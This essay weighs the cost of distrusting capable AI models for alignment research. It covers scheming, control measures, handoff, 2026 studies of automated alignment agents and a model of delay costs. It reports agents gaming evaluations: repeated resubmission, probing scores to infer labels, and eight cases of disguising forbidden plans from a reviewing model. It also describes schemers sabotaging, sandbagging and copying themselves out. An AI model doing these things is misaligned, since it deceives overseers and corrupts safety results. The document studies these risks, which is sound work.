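# The cost to alignment research of distrusting capable AI models

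## What are automated alignment research, scheming and distrust?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to check that they do. AI models can now do parts of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Each agent takes one known fault of AI models, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear, and looks for a way to train it out. It searches the literature, proposes a method, trains a second model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, reads the scores on safety tests and tries again. When human researchers do these steps themselves, their time limits how fast the work goes.

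Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has a model of this kind and a backlog of safety experiments waiting for staff. The results will decide how the laboratory trains its next, more capable model. The current model could start the experiments today, and it has passed every test of good behaviour the staff could devise. But a model with hidden goals would also pass if it could recognise the tests, and the staff have no way to tell whether theirs is such a model. They can let it run the experiments, under more or less supervision, or do the work themselves and get less done.

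Nobody has shown that a laboratory is in this position today. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. But alignment researchers told a journalist for Transformer's 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that they had no standard way to tell that a model is ready to take on alignment research.

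### Alignment, automation and scheming

Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how well or how ethically it does it. As Transformer points out, an aligned system may be too weak to succeed at its task, and a system that faithfully runs a phishing campaign for a criminal is aligned with the criminal.

Automated alignment research is alignment research in which AI models do a large part of the work. This can range from a model writing the code for an experiment and plotting the results, while people choose the question and interpret the answer, to models carrying out a whole project from first idea to finished result. One measure of the gain is a speed-up factor, the number of months of unaided research that a team gets done in one month with AI help.

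A model is scheming if it behaves well in training and tests as a strategy for gaining power later, for goals its developer did not intend. According to Carlsmith, a model with bad values can scheme only if it also understands its own situation, makes plans and acts on them, and has long-term goals that behaving well now could help it achieve.

Models can behave badly without scheming. They flatter users and sometimes cheat on coding tasks by getting round the tests that grade their work. A model that does this is trying to score well on the current task. Carlsmith compares the developer to an employer reviewing an employee's work. Ordinary review may be enough if the employee makes honest mistakes or wants a good appraisal. An employer who suspects that the employee wants the company to fail needs a different standard of review, because that employee will have studied the review process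 and hidden the damage where reviewers are unlikely to look.

A schemer doing research could cause damage in several ways. It could sabotage the work, for example by leaving a flaw in a safety method. It could sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. Sandbagging is hard to detect because every result the model hands over may be correct, even though it could have produced better ones. The model could also use the access it is given for research to do something else, such as copy itself out of the developer's computers or manipulate the staff.

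An untrusted model is one that is capable enough to do harm and that its developer cannot show to be free of scheming. Even an entirely honest model remains untrusted until someone can demonstrate its honesty, and commercial incentives may not produce that demonstration. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny note that a schemer waiting for a chance to act looks just as good as other AIs, and possibly better. A company that responds only to revenue therefore has little short-term reason to find a robust solution to scheming.

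### The probability of scheming and the policy

"Distrust" can mean a developer's estimate of how likely a model is to be scheming, or it can mean the rules under which the developer uses the model. A developer may put the probability of scheming at 2 per cent and still design its safeguards as if it were 100 per cent. Control measures are safeguards intended to prevent catastrophe even if the model is scheming, so adopting them doesn't imply any particular estimate of how likely scheming is.

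*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the step from estimate to policy. A principal (here, the developer) must decide whether to let an agent (the AI system) choose on her behalf. She is uncertain how closely the agent's values match hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and which acts are available to it (its reach). The probability of scheming is mainly an estimate about values, so the developer must still weigh accuracy and reach.

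Their most demanding case is universal delegation, in which the principal is willing to hand over any decision whatever. Write π for her beliefs, u for her utility function, A for a set of available acts and B(A) for the act the agent would pick from it. Universal delegation then requires

E_π[u(B(A))] ≥ E_π[u(a)]

for every set A and every act a in it. In words, she must expect the agent's choice to be at least as good as any choice she could make herself, on every problem. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under some structural assumptions, this holds only if the principal would come round to the agent's preferences between acts once she learned exactly what it believes and wants. That is close to perfect alignment.

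Delegating one type of problem requires much less. The principal compares the results she expects on the problems she would face alone with those she expects on the problems the agent would face. A misaligned agent can win that comparison if it is much more accurate than she is, or if it can do things that she cannot. People hire financial advisers on these terms, even though the advisers charge fees they would rather not pay. An agent's extra abilities can also count against delegation, since they may include sophisticated manipulation. The proofs assume that both parties hold consistent beliefs and maximise expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues concede is rarely true of neural networks. They treat their results as a benchmark and expect opaque systems to make the problem harder.

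An estimate of the probability of scheming therefore informs a developer's policy but doesn't determine it on its own. Two developers who both estimate 2 per cent can reasonably act differently if one has more to lose from sabotage, or a better way to get the work done without the model. The break-even probability for two policies is the probability of scheming at which they carry equal expected risk.

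### Refusal, checked use and handoff

The laboratory with the queue of experiments can choose among three broad policies. Under refusal, it keeps the model out of its safety research and staff run the experiments. Under checked use, the model runs them, but the lab relies on the model's research only where people or other systems can verify it, and control measures stay in place. Under handoff, the lab lets AI models run safety research and make related decisions without human checks that would stop a schemer.

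Redwood Research describes handoff, also called deference, as an arrangement in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their more capable successors and keeping them aligned, manage outside risks such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. Handoff differs from full automation. Carlsmith reserves "handoff" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. Short of that, a laboratory could let automated research run at its own pace while people evaluate the output as it arrives and step in only when they find a problem.

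Greenblatt and Stastny describe trust as a spectrum. At one end, the developer treats the model as maximally untrusted and plans as if it were a worst-case schemer. At the other end, full deference, the developer uses and trusts the AI for everything, and would be in trouble if the AI turned out to be seeking power for its own ends. Both how much the developer relies on the model and how exposed it is to misalignment can vary continuously. A developer might keep weak safeguards that give some assurance against the less cunning kinds of misaligned model. Or it might rely on the model's judgement in one hard-to-check subject while people keep doing the corresponding work in others.

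Trust can also differ from task to task. For some tasks, the laboratory could accept the model's conclusions without verifying them but restrict what the model may do to reach them, while keeping full control measures for everything else. Redwood Research expects such selective deference to matter well before anyone defers completely. How far a developer should move along the spectrum depends partly on its lead time, which is the time it can spend on safety before a rival reaches the same capabilities, since a developer with very little lead time may find every alternative to handoff worse.

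### Empirical and conceptual research

Checked use requires research that somebody can check, and alignment research varies a good deal in how easy it is to check. Carlsmith sorts fields by how people judge the work. In some fields, people can mostly judge it by a number, such as whether the error rate fell. Chen and colleagues chose problems of this kind. They use a benchmark score rather than a person's fallible opinion to judge whether a fix has worked, and they give this as a reason to think the work is comparatively safe to automate.

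Most sciences are looser than that. Biologists argue over whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but further experiments narrow the disagreement, and experts have a fairly strong record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this category, which he calls empirical. One of his examples is a 2025 study in which Baker and colleagues trained a model against the bad intentions that appeared in its written reasoning. The training hid the cheating but didn't remove it. A sceptic can rerun the experiment or test other predictions that follow from the interpretation.

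Conceptual research lacks this support. People reach a view by thinking and arguing, but they get no result that shows whether they were right, at least not by the time they need to know. One of Carlsmith's examples is the 2025 document by Shah and colleagues that sets out Google DeepMind's overall approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence. Readers can look for gaps in such a strategy and may be able to test parts of it, but they must rely on judgement to decide whether the whole would work for systems that nobody has built yet.

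The distinction depends on how people evaluate research, not on how deep the thinking is. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research under this definition because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Work can also move from one category to the other, as some hypotheses about deceptive AI systems did when models became capable enough to study in experiments. A single topic can include both kinds of work. Proposing that two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge was conceptual research, while measuring whether the judge then reaches the right answer is empirical.

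Hard-to-check work is research whose quality experts cannot reliably judge by experiment or proof, and conceptual alignment research is the main example. Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record of judging such work, and points to persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics. Alignment researchers already disagree about which alignment research is good, even though they mostly believe its human authors are doing their best. A developer cannot avoid conceptual work by sticking to experiments, because somebody still has to combine the results into a judgement that a particular system is safe enough.

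### From Leike's proposal to the plans of 2026

In March 2022, while working on alignment at OpenAI, Leike proposed "a minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He reasoned that people might never solve the alignment of every future system by themselves, but they might build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, which could then help with the rest. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster than they do and try many things in parallel, and judging an idea is often easier than having one. He also warned that a very similar system might accelerate AI development in general more than it accelerated alignment. Carlsmith uses the shortened term "alignment MVP" in a stricter sense, for an AI system that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts.

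OpenAI turned the idea into a programme in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it at great scale, and solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. To test its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its techniques caught the worst of them. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*). Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic. According to Transformer, he still hopes for a model that does alignment research as well as his colleagues do and that they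 trust more than themselves.

Carlsmith argued for the proposal more carefully in a 2025 essay. If people could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence without help from AI, they could also build an alignment MVP, which is no harder, and use it for the remaining work. So the route through an alignment MVP is possible whenever the unaided route is, and it may be possible even when the unaided route is not. Carlsmith also believes it is much easier, though he allows that others may disagree. The argument shows that a route exists, but not that a developer will complete it. He thinks developers could plausibly fail because nobody may be able to evaluate the research well enough, the models may scheme, or developers may not give the work enough time and computing power.

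By 2026 the leading companies were describing automated research as part of their plans. Anthropic's stated reason, given in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), is that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. OpenAI has changed how it describes its aims. In October 2025 it set a goal of having a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The following June, its leaders spoke instead of AI systems doing a significant fraction of the research "in tandem" with its own staff, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026). That September, OpenAI said it had reached an earlier goal, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was making strong progress towards the 2028 goal. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could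 set its own research questions with less human supervision.

OpenAI expects automated research to produce tools for AI safety as well as more capable models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people at the company still set the priorities, assess the results and decide what to develop or deploy, so its declared policy is for now closer to checked use than to handoff. The company also says it does not know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors with little human involvement. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who runs the nonprofit Resolution, told Reed (2026) in June that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for keeping superintelligence under control. He thinks the plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they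 will.

A developer who refuses a capable model's help with alignment research loses work that might have made later systems safer, and may not have time to replace it. But the model may be scheming, and accepting its help would give it a part in the research that the safety of those systems depends on.

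## How much alignment research can AI models do today?

A developer who refuses a model's help loses only the work the model could have done well. In 2026 several groups tried to measure that work by giving AI agents research problems and comparing their results with people's. The agents did well when they could use a score to check whether an idea had worked, and poorly when they had to judge that for themselves.

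### Repairing known faults

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues covers ten known faults in AI models. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with two to seven billion parameters.

At the start of a run, four other agents survey earlier methods and describe them in enough detail to reproduce them. Each of the five research agents then picks a method and describes it in a short paper before it has any results, so it can't change the rationale afterwards. A separate copy of the model reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies answers from a more capable model. If the code passes, the agent trains the small model and sends it to an isolated program for scoring. The score and code go on a shared forum, where the other agents can borrow from them.

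The score for a benchmark b is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

Here baseline_b is the small model's score before training, and 1 is a perfect score. A result of 1 means the fault no longer shows up on that benchmark, 0 means no change, and a negative result means training made the model worse. Each fault has three to five benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the results, which penalises uneven fixes. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another has an ordinary average of 50 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent, and a method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

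The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to the figures that Anthropic published with the study.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
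| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
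| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The rows use different small models and different benchmarks, so the percentages don't show which faults are hardest in general.

To check whether the agents had only found a way to pass particular tests, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from them. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also held when they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also ran Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and grades its worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault and at almost every length of conversation.

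This success depended on having several benchmarks for each fault. In a further experiment, described on Anthropic's research blog, a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark. The winning method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents hadn't seen, it closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 per cent on the other. So somebody has to build several good tests of a fault before we can rely on agents to fix it.

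The fixes also made the small models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any single drop could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. The study rejected methods that significantly damaged general ability, but its check used so few questions that it could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The reward-hacking method, which has the highest score in the table, also lowered its model's score on a maths test by 10 points.

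A developer mostly wants help aligning its next model, which will be more capable than the one doing the work. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training, and told it to fix all ten faults together by writing training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the two models score close together on an index of general capability, at 156 and 158. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the result doesn't show whether it could fix faults outside the ten.

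### The comparison with 28 researchers

To see how people would do on the same task, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety. Each had already written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and write it up, but the idea had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The team implemented each idea, trained the small model with it three times and scored the results in the usual way.

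On all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed about 10 per cent of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67 per cent. For sycophancy, the figures were 12 and 26 per cent. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers had one attempt and the agents had about 150 for each fault. The human researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't tell when their score on one benchmark hadn't changed, which alone can reduce a result to zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. Luck also raises the agents' figure, since the highest of 150 noisy scores will usually be somewhat too high.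 Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

Anthropic said in the study's original title that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. When Chen and colleagues released the study as a paper, they dropped that word, limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures and described the human methods as "one-shot". They read the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

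The agents didn't seem to need a person to suggest where to start. The 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas did about as well as another 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. However, all the agents had first read a survey of the published literature, so they were drawing on years of human research.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and excluded those results. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it disguised a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed the code.

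### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

An earlier experiment gave agents a problem closer to the long-term aims of alignment research. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a version of this problem by using a weak AI model to teach a stronger one. The weak model labels the training examples, often wrongly, and researchers try to find out how much of the strong model's ability can emerge despite the bad labels.

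The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result with the new method − weak teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − weak teacher's result)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a method that gets it to 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.75.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the human researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's own account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), gives the same two figures and puts the cost at about $18,000.

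The comparison somewhat favoured the agents. The nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour days, compared with 14 days for the two people. The people were also adapting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. And the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them use the test scores to improve their answers. One trick was to change a single answer and work out the correct label from whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the ways the agents gamed the task, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block the old ones.

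Results on new problems are therefore more informative than the 0.97. Wen and colleagues applied the agents' two best methods to maths and coding, adjusting only the settings. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse.

The one attempt to carry a method over to a large commercial model failed. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and got an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The technical report gives the method's PGR as 0.78, well short of the top score, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method. So one good method didn't transfer, but we don't know whether the best one would have. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't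 get a clear enough signal from Sonnet 4, because they tried only one simple way of asking it to compare replies. They also warn that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

People helped in this experiment by sending the agents in different directions. For instance, one agent got a hint to use tools for looking inside models, and another got a hint to change the weighting of the training data. Without such hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, although they still got almost three times the human result. Chen and colleagues found no comparable benefit when they gave each of five agents a different human idea. The agents explored more widely at first but converged after about 20 methods.

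Anthropic says the experiment does not mean that current models are "general-purpose alignment scientists". Its researchers chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without such a measure. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and web access to write a paper good enough for a top conference. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't look up their findings. The researchers who wrote them, after months of work on the same question, reviewed the agent's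 work.

The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers. The papers received overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, and somewhat better marks for originality, 3 and 2 out of 4. The reviewers thought the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and said the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The agent's initial ideas were often sensible and close to the directions the human authors had taken. But it tested them on small datasets it had hand-picked or made up, and presented the negative results as substantial findings. In both runs, it gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. It finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

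Kirgis and colleagues had told the agent to send its drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agent needed to redesign the study, but it added caveats to the text instead. AI models may therefore already be useful for critiquing research that they cannot yet do well themselves.

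Chen and colleagues used the same underlying model, so a more capable model can't explain the difference between the two studies. Their agents received a score after every half-hour of training and could drop whatever didn't work. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent had to decide what would count as an answer and when an approach had failed. To check whether the software around the model had also held it back, the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

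Two papers are a small sample, and the study tested AI research in general, not alignment research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limits but consider the papers plainly poor, and they released material from the study so that other experts can judge. They plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

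Papers written by AI have sometimes passed blind peer review. In 2025, three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 were submitted to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues regard this as weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

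### Reported speed-ups

Most researchers use AI for parts of their own work rather than handing a whole project to an agent, and the gain from that is harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of what they produced was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

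Gains in speed and in value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish in one month what would have taken her three months by hand, but half of that work is dashboards and extra charts she wouldn't have bothered to make without it. She is three times as fast but has produced perhaps one and a half times as much of value. In one question, METR asked how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. That is close to the definition of a speed-up factor, so the lower figures are the better guide to what a developer would lose by refusing to use AI.

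Even those figures may be too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated the effect of AI on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know about that finding, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, which could have skewed the sample. The respondents were software engineers, academics, founders and other technical workers, not specifically alignment researchers.

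OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent activity for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

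OpenAI also found that its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But the company had much more computing power by then, so agents can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such counts, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. For example, if coding and running experiments take up half of a project, agents that did this part instantly would only double its speed. The figures cover the whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, and OpenAI doesn't report alignment research separately.

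In June 2025 the safety researcher Braun published *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, based on his own work on splitting a neural network into parts that people can understand. He thought that AI tools had recently made this work 1.5 to 2 times as fast. He expected another 6 to 12 months of better tools to make it 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier, even if AI models themselves stopped improving. Much of his team's time went on trying small variations of an algorithm, which an agent could do.

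Two months later Braun cut the forecast to 1.5 to 2 times. He still believed the original figure for the work he had been doing then, but his team had since moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that used to finish in under an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret, so it made more sense to think carefully about which variation to try. Both estimates predate the models in the 2026 studies, but the correction shows how the gain can shrink within a single project as experiments become slower and their results less clear.

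### Which work is available now?

A developer that refuses to use current models gives up a fast and cheap way to search for training methods that fix a fault, provided that there are good tests for the fault. It also loses help with surveying literature, writing code, running experiments and criticising drafts. Agents can do much of the work on well-defined tasks that take a person several hours, if somebody corrects them. On present evidence, a developer loses much less by keeping models away from decisions about what to study, what evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach, because models make these decisions badly.

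Some faults have no good test. Chen and colleagues note that some may be new, or may have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a benchmark. Existing tests can also miss serious problems. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's automated evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in one checkpoint that showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated cyberattack. An agent trying to improve that model's scores would have had little reason to look for the problem.

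Slow experiments are another obstacle. The agents in the August study could try hundreds of ideas because each idea took half an hour of training to test. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Developers' training methods could widen this gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that rewarding models for answers a computer can verify may make them better at capabilities research than at alignment research.

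None of these experiments tested agents on conceptual alignment research, such as judging an overall safety strategy. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested drew bad conclusions even where it could have run a better experiment. There is little reason to expect it to do better on questions that no experiment can settle, where people would also find its mistakes harder to notice.

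## When does a delay in using the models cost safety?

A developer that distrusts a model may only want to delay using it, for example until the developer has better tests for scheming. Whether the delay makes later systems less safe depends on what the people building more capable models do in the meantime. If they continue at full speed, safety researchers will have less time left when they finally start using AI. The researchers may lose nothing if the builders wait too.

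### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI models help build more capable models, which are better at building the next ones. In the safety loop, developers do safety work with models they can already handle safely. The results let them handle more capable models safely, and those models can do more safety work.

He compares the capability frontier, which is how capable the best existing systems are, with the safety range, which is how capable a system can be while people can still keep it safe. If the capabilities loop pushes the frontier beyond the safety range, people may lose control. The safety loop can prevent this by extending the range fast enough to stay ahead of the frontier. It can also help people hold the frontier back, for instance by producing better evidence of danger or better ways to verify an agreement to slow down. But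 holding the frontier back also hinders the safety loop, because safety researchers then have to work without more capable models.

In Carlsmith's worst case, AI speeds up the capabilities feedback loop while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few. He expects them to run out of time unless little safety work remains or developers slow down a great deal.

### Distrust on one side only

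A developer can cause that worst case itself. Suppose the laboratory with the backlog of safety experiments bans its model from safety research, while its engineers keep using it to write training code for the successor. The successor arrives about as soon as it would have without the ban, but the safety team has finished less work by then. Carlsmith calls this "reverse d/acc" because it reverses Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive technologies relative to harmful ones.

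The ban also gives the laboratory little protection, because a scheming model that writes training code could still tamper with the successor directly. There is a case for extra caution with safety research, since a false result there could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, while sabotaged capabilities work may just produce a weaker model. That is a reason to check the safety research more carefully, but the extra caution doesn't delay the successor.

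Some people who reject AI help with alignment avoid this inconsistency because they also want to stop the capabilities loop. Leahy and colleagues argued in 2024 that using AI to solve alignment puts the steps in the wrong order, because people must solve alignment before they can safely get useful work from AI. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, went further. As Carlsmith understood their position in early 2024, they thought that even human researchers would need enhanced intelligence to solve the problem, which would probably require a long global pause in AI development.

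Carlsmith disagrees with the critics mainly because he doubts that anyone can achieve the pause they want. He thinks it would be "extremely foolish" to give up now on using AI for alignment, though he accepts that it may not work. If the critics persuaded developers to refuse AI's help with alignment but not to pause, developers would distrust AI for alignment work but not for capabilities work.

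### How long can a team wait?

To illustrate the effect of a delay with invented numbers, suppose a safety team does 1 unit of research a month unaided and 4 units a month with AI help, a speed-up factor of 4. The team needs to complete 60 units before a dangerous system arrives in 24 months. It would complete 24 units without AI and 96 with AI from the first day.

Now suppose it waits d months before using AI. It does 1 unit in each month of waiting and 4 in each month that remains:

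research done = d + 4(24 − d) = 96 − 3d

The total is at least 60 units as long as the delay, d, is no more than 12 months. A team that waits exactly a year does 12 units in the first year and 48 in the second. If it waits one month longer, it does only 57 in total.

For a speed-up factor s, a deadline T months away and a requirement of W units, the longest affordable wait is

d = (sT − W) / (s − 1)

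provided that AI help is needed at all and that using it from the start would be enough.

The first year of waiting looks harmless here only because the team knows it needs 60 units. In reality, nobody knows the requirement. If it were equally likely to be anything from 40 to 100 units, waiting a year would lower the team's chance of doing enough from 93 per cent to 33 per cent, a loss of 5 percentage points for each month.

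The calculation also assumes that all research is interchangeable and that work done with AI is as sound as work done without it. If AI speeds up experiments but not conceptual research, waiting delays only the experiments. If the model is sabotaging its work, real progress is less than 4 units a month.

### Why waiting gets more expensive

If AI help makes a team s times as fast, the team loses s − 1 months' worth of unaided research for each month it waits. That is half a month when s is 1.5 and nine months when s is 10. METR's respondents reported median gains in value of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the present loss between 0.4 and 1 month. That range is uncertain, and Anthropic acknowledges in its account of its August study that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI.

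The timing of a delay can therefore matter more than its length. Suppose the speed-up factor is 1.5 this year and 10 next year. The team loses 6 units by refusing AI help for all of this year, and 108 by refusing it for all of next year. On this reckoning, a developer that wants to delay for some months as a precaution should do so early.

But early use can have benefits beyond its monthly output. Researchers who work with today's models learn what goes wrong and build the software that later models will need. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that using AI for safety work should already be a priority. If learning to use AI well takes six months, a team that waits until the speed-up is large will lose six of its most valuable months to learning.

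Carlsmith also acknowledges the opposite risk, that people may put a lot of effort into automating work that the next model would have made easy, and waste time they could have spent on research. He doesn't propose a split between doing safety work now and preparing to automate it. A small but continuous effort to use current models would limit the losses from both delay and premature automation.

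### When waiting also postpones the deadline

So far the dangerous system has arrived after 24 months whatever the team does. But the same caution that keeps a model out of safety research may also slow down the people who are building its successor. Let each month of waiting postpone the deadline by k months. The team now has T + kd months in all, and spends d of them without AI:

research done = d + s(T + kd − d) = sT + d(1 − s + sk)

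Waiting costs nothing if the bracket is zero or more, which means

k ≥ (s − 1) / s

A month of waiting loses s − 1 units, and a month added at the end, when the team has AI help, adds s units. If s is 4, a one-month wait loses 3 units, and the team needs three quarters of an extra month to make them up.

| Speed-up factor | Research lost per month of waiting | Postponement needed to make up the loss |
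|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 units | 0.33 months |
| 2 | 1 unit | 0.5 months |
| 4 | 3 units | 0.75 months |
| 10 | 9 units | 0.9 months |

A smaller postponement of the deadline still helps. If each month of waiting moves the deadline by half a month, the team with a factor of 4 loses 1 unit for each month it waits instead of 3. It could then wait 36 months and still complete its 60 units, because the deadline would move from month 24 to month 42.

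Under one-sided distrust k is zero, since the capabilities researchers carry on as before. Now suppose they give up AI help too, and that AI would have made their work c times as fast. In a month without it, they make as much progress as they would have made with it in 1/c of a month, so the dangerous system arrives 1 − 1/c months later. The safety team needs a postponement of (s − 1)/s months, which equals 1 − 1/s, so the delay doesn't reduce safety if c is at least s.

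Doing both capabilities and safety work without AI loses no safety research if AI speeds up capabilities at least as much as safety. If AI makes capabilities work 10 times faster and safety work 4 times faster, each month of waiting adds 0.6 units to what the safety team completes. If AI makes capabilities work only twice as fast, with safety work still 4 times faster, each month of waiting loses 1 unit. This assumes that no rival is close behind, because a rival that keeps using AI can build the dangerous system first.

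### Which fields will speed up first?

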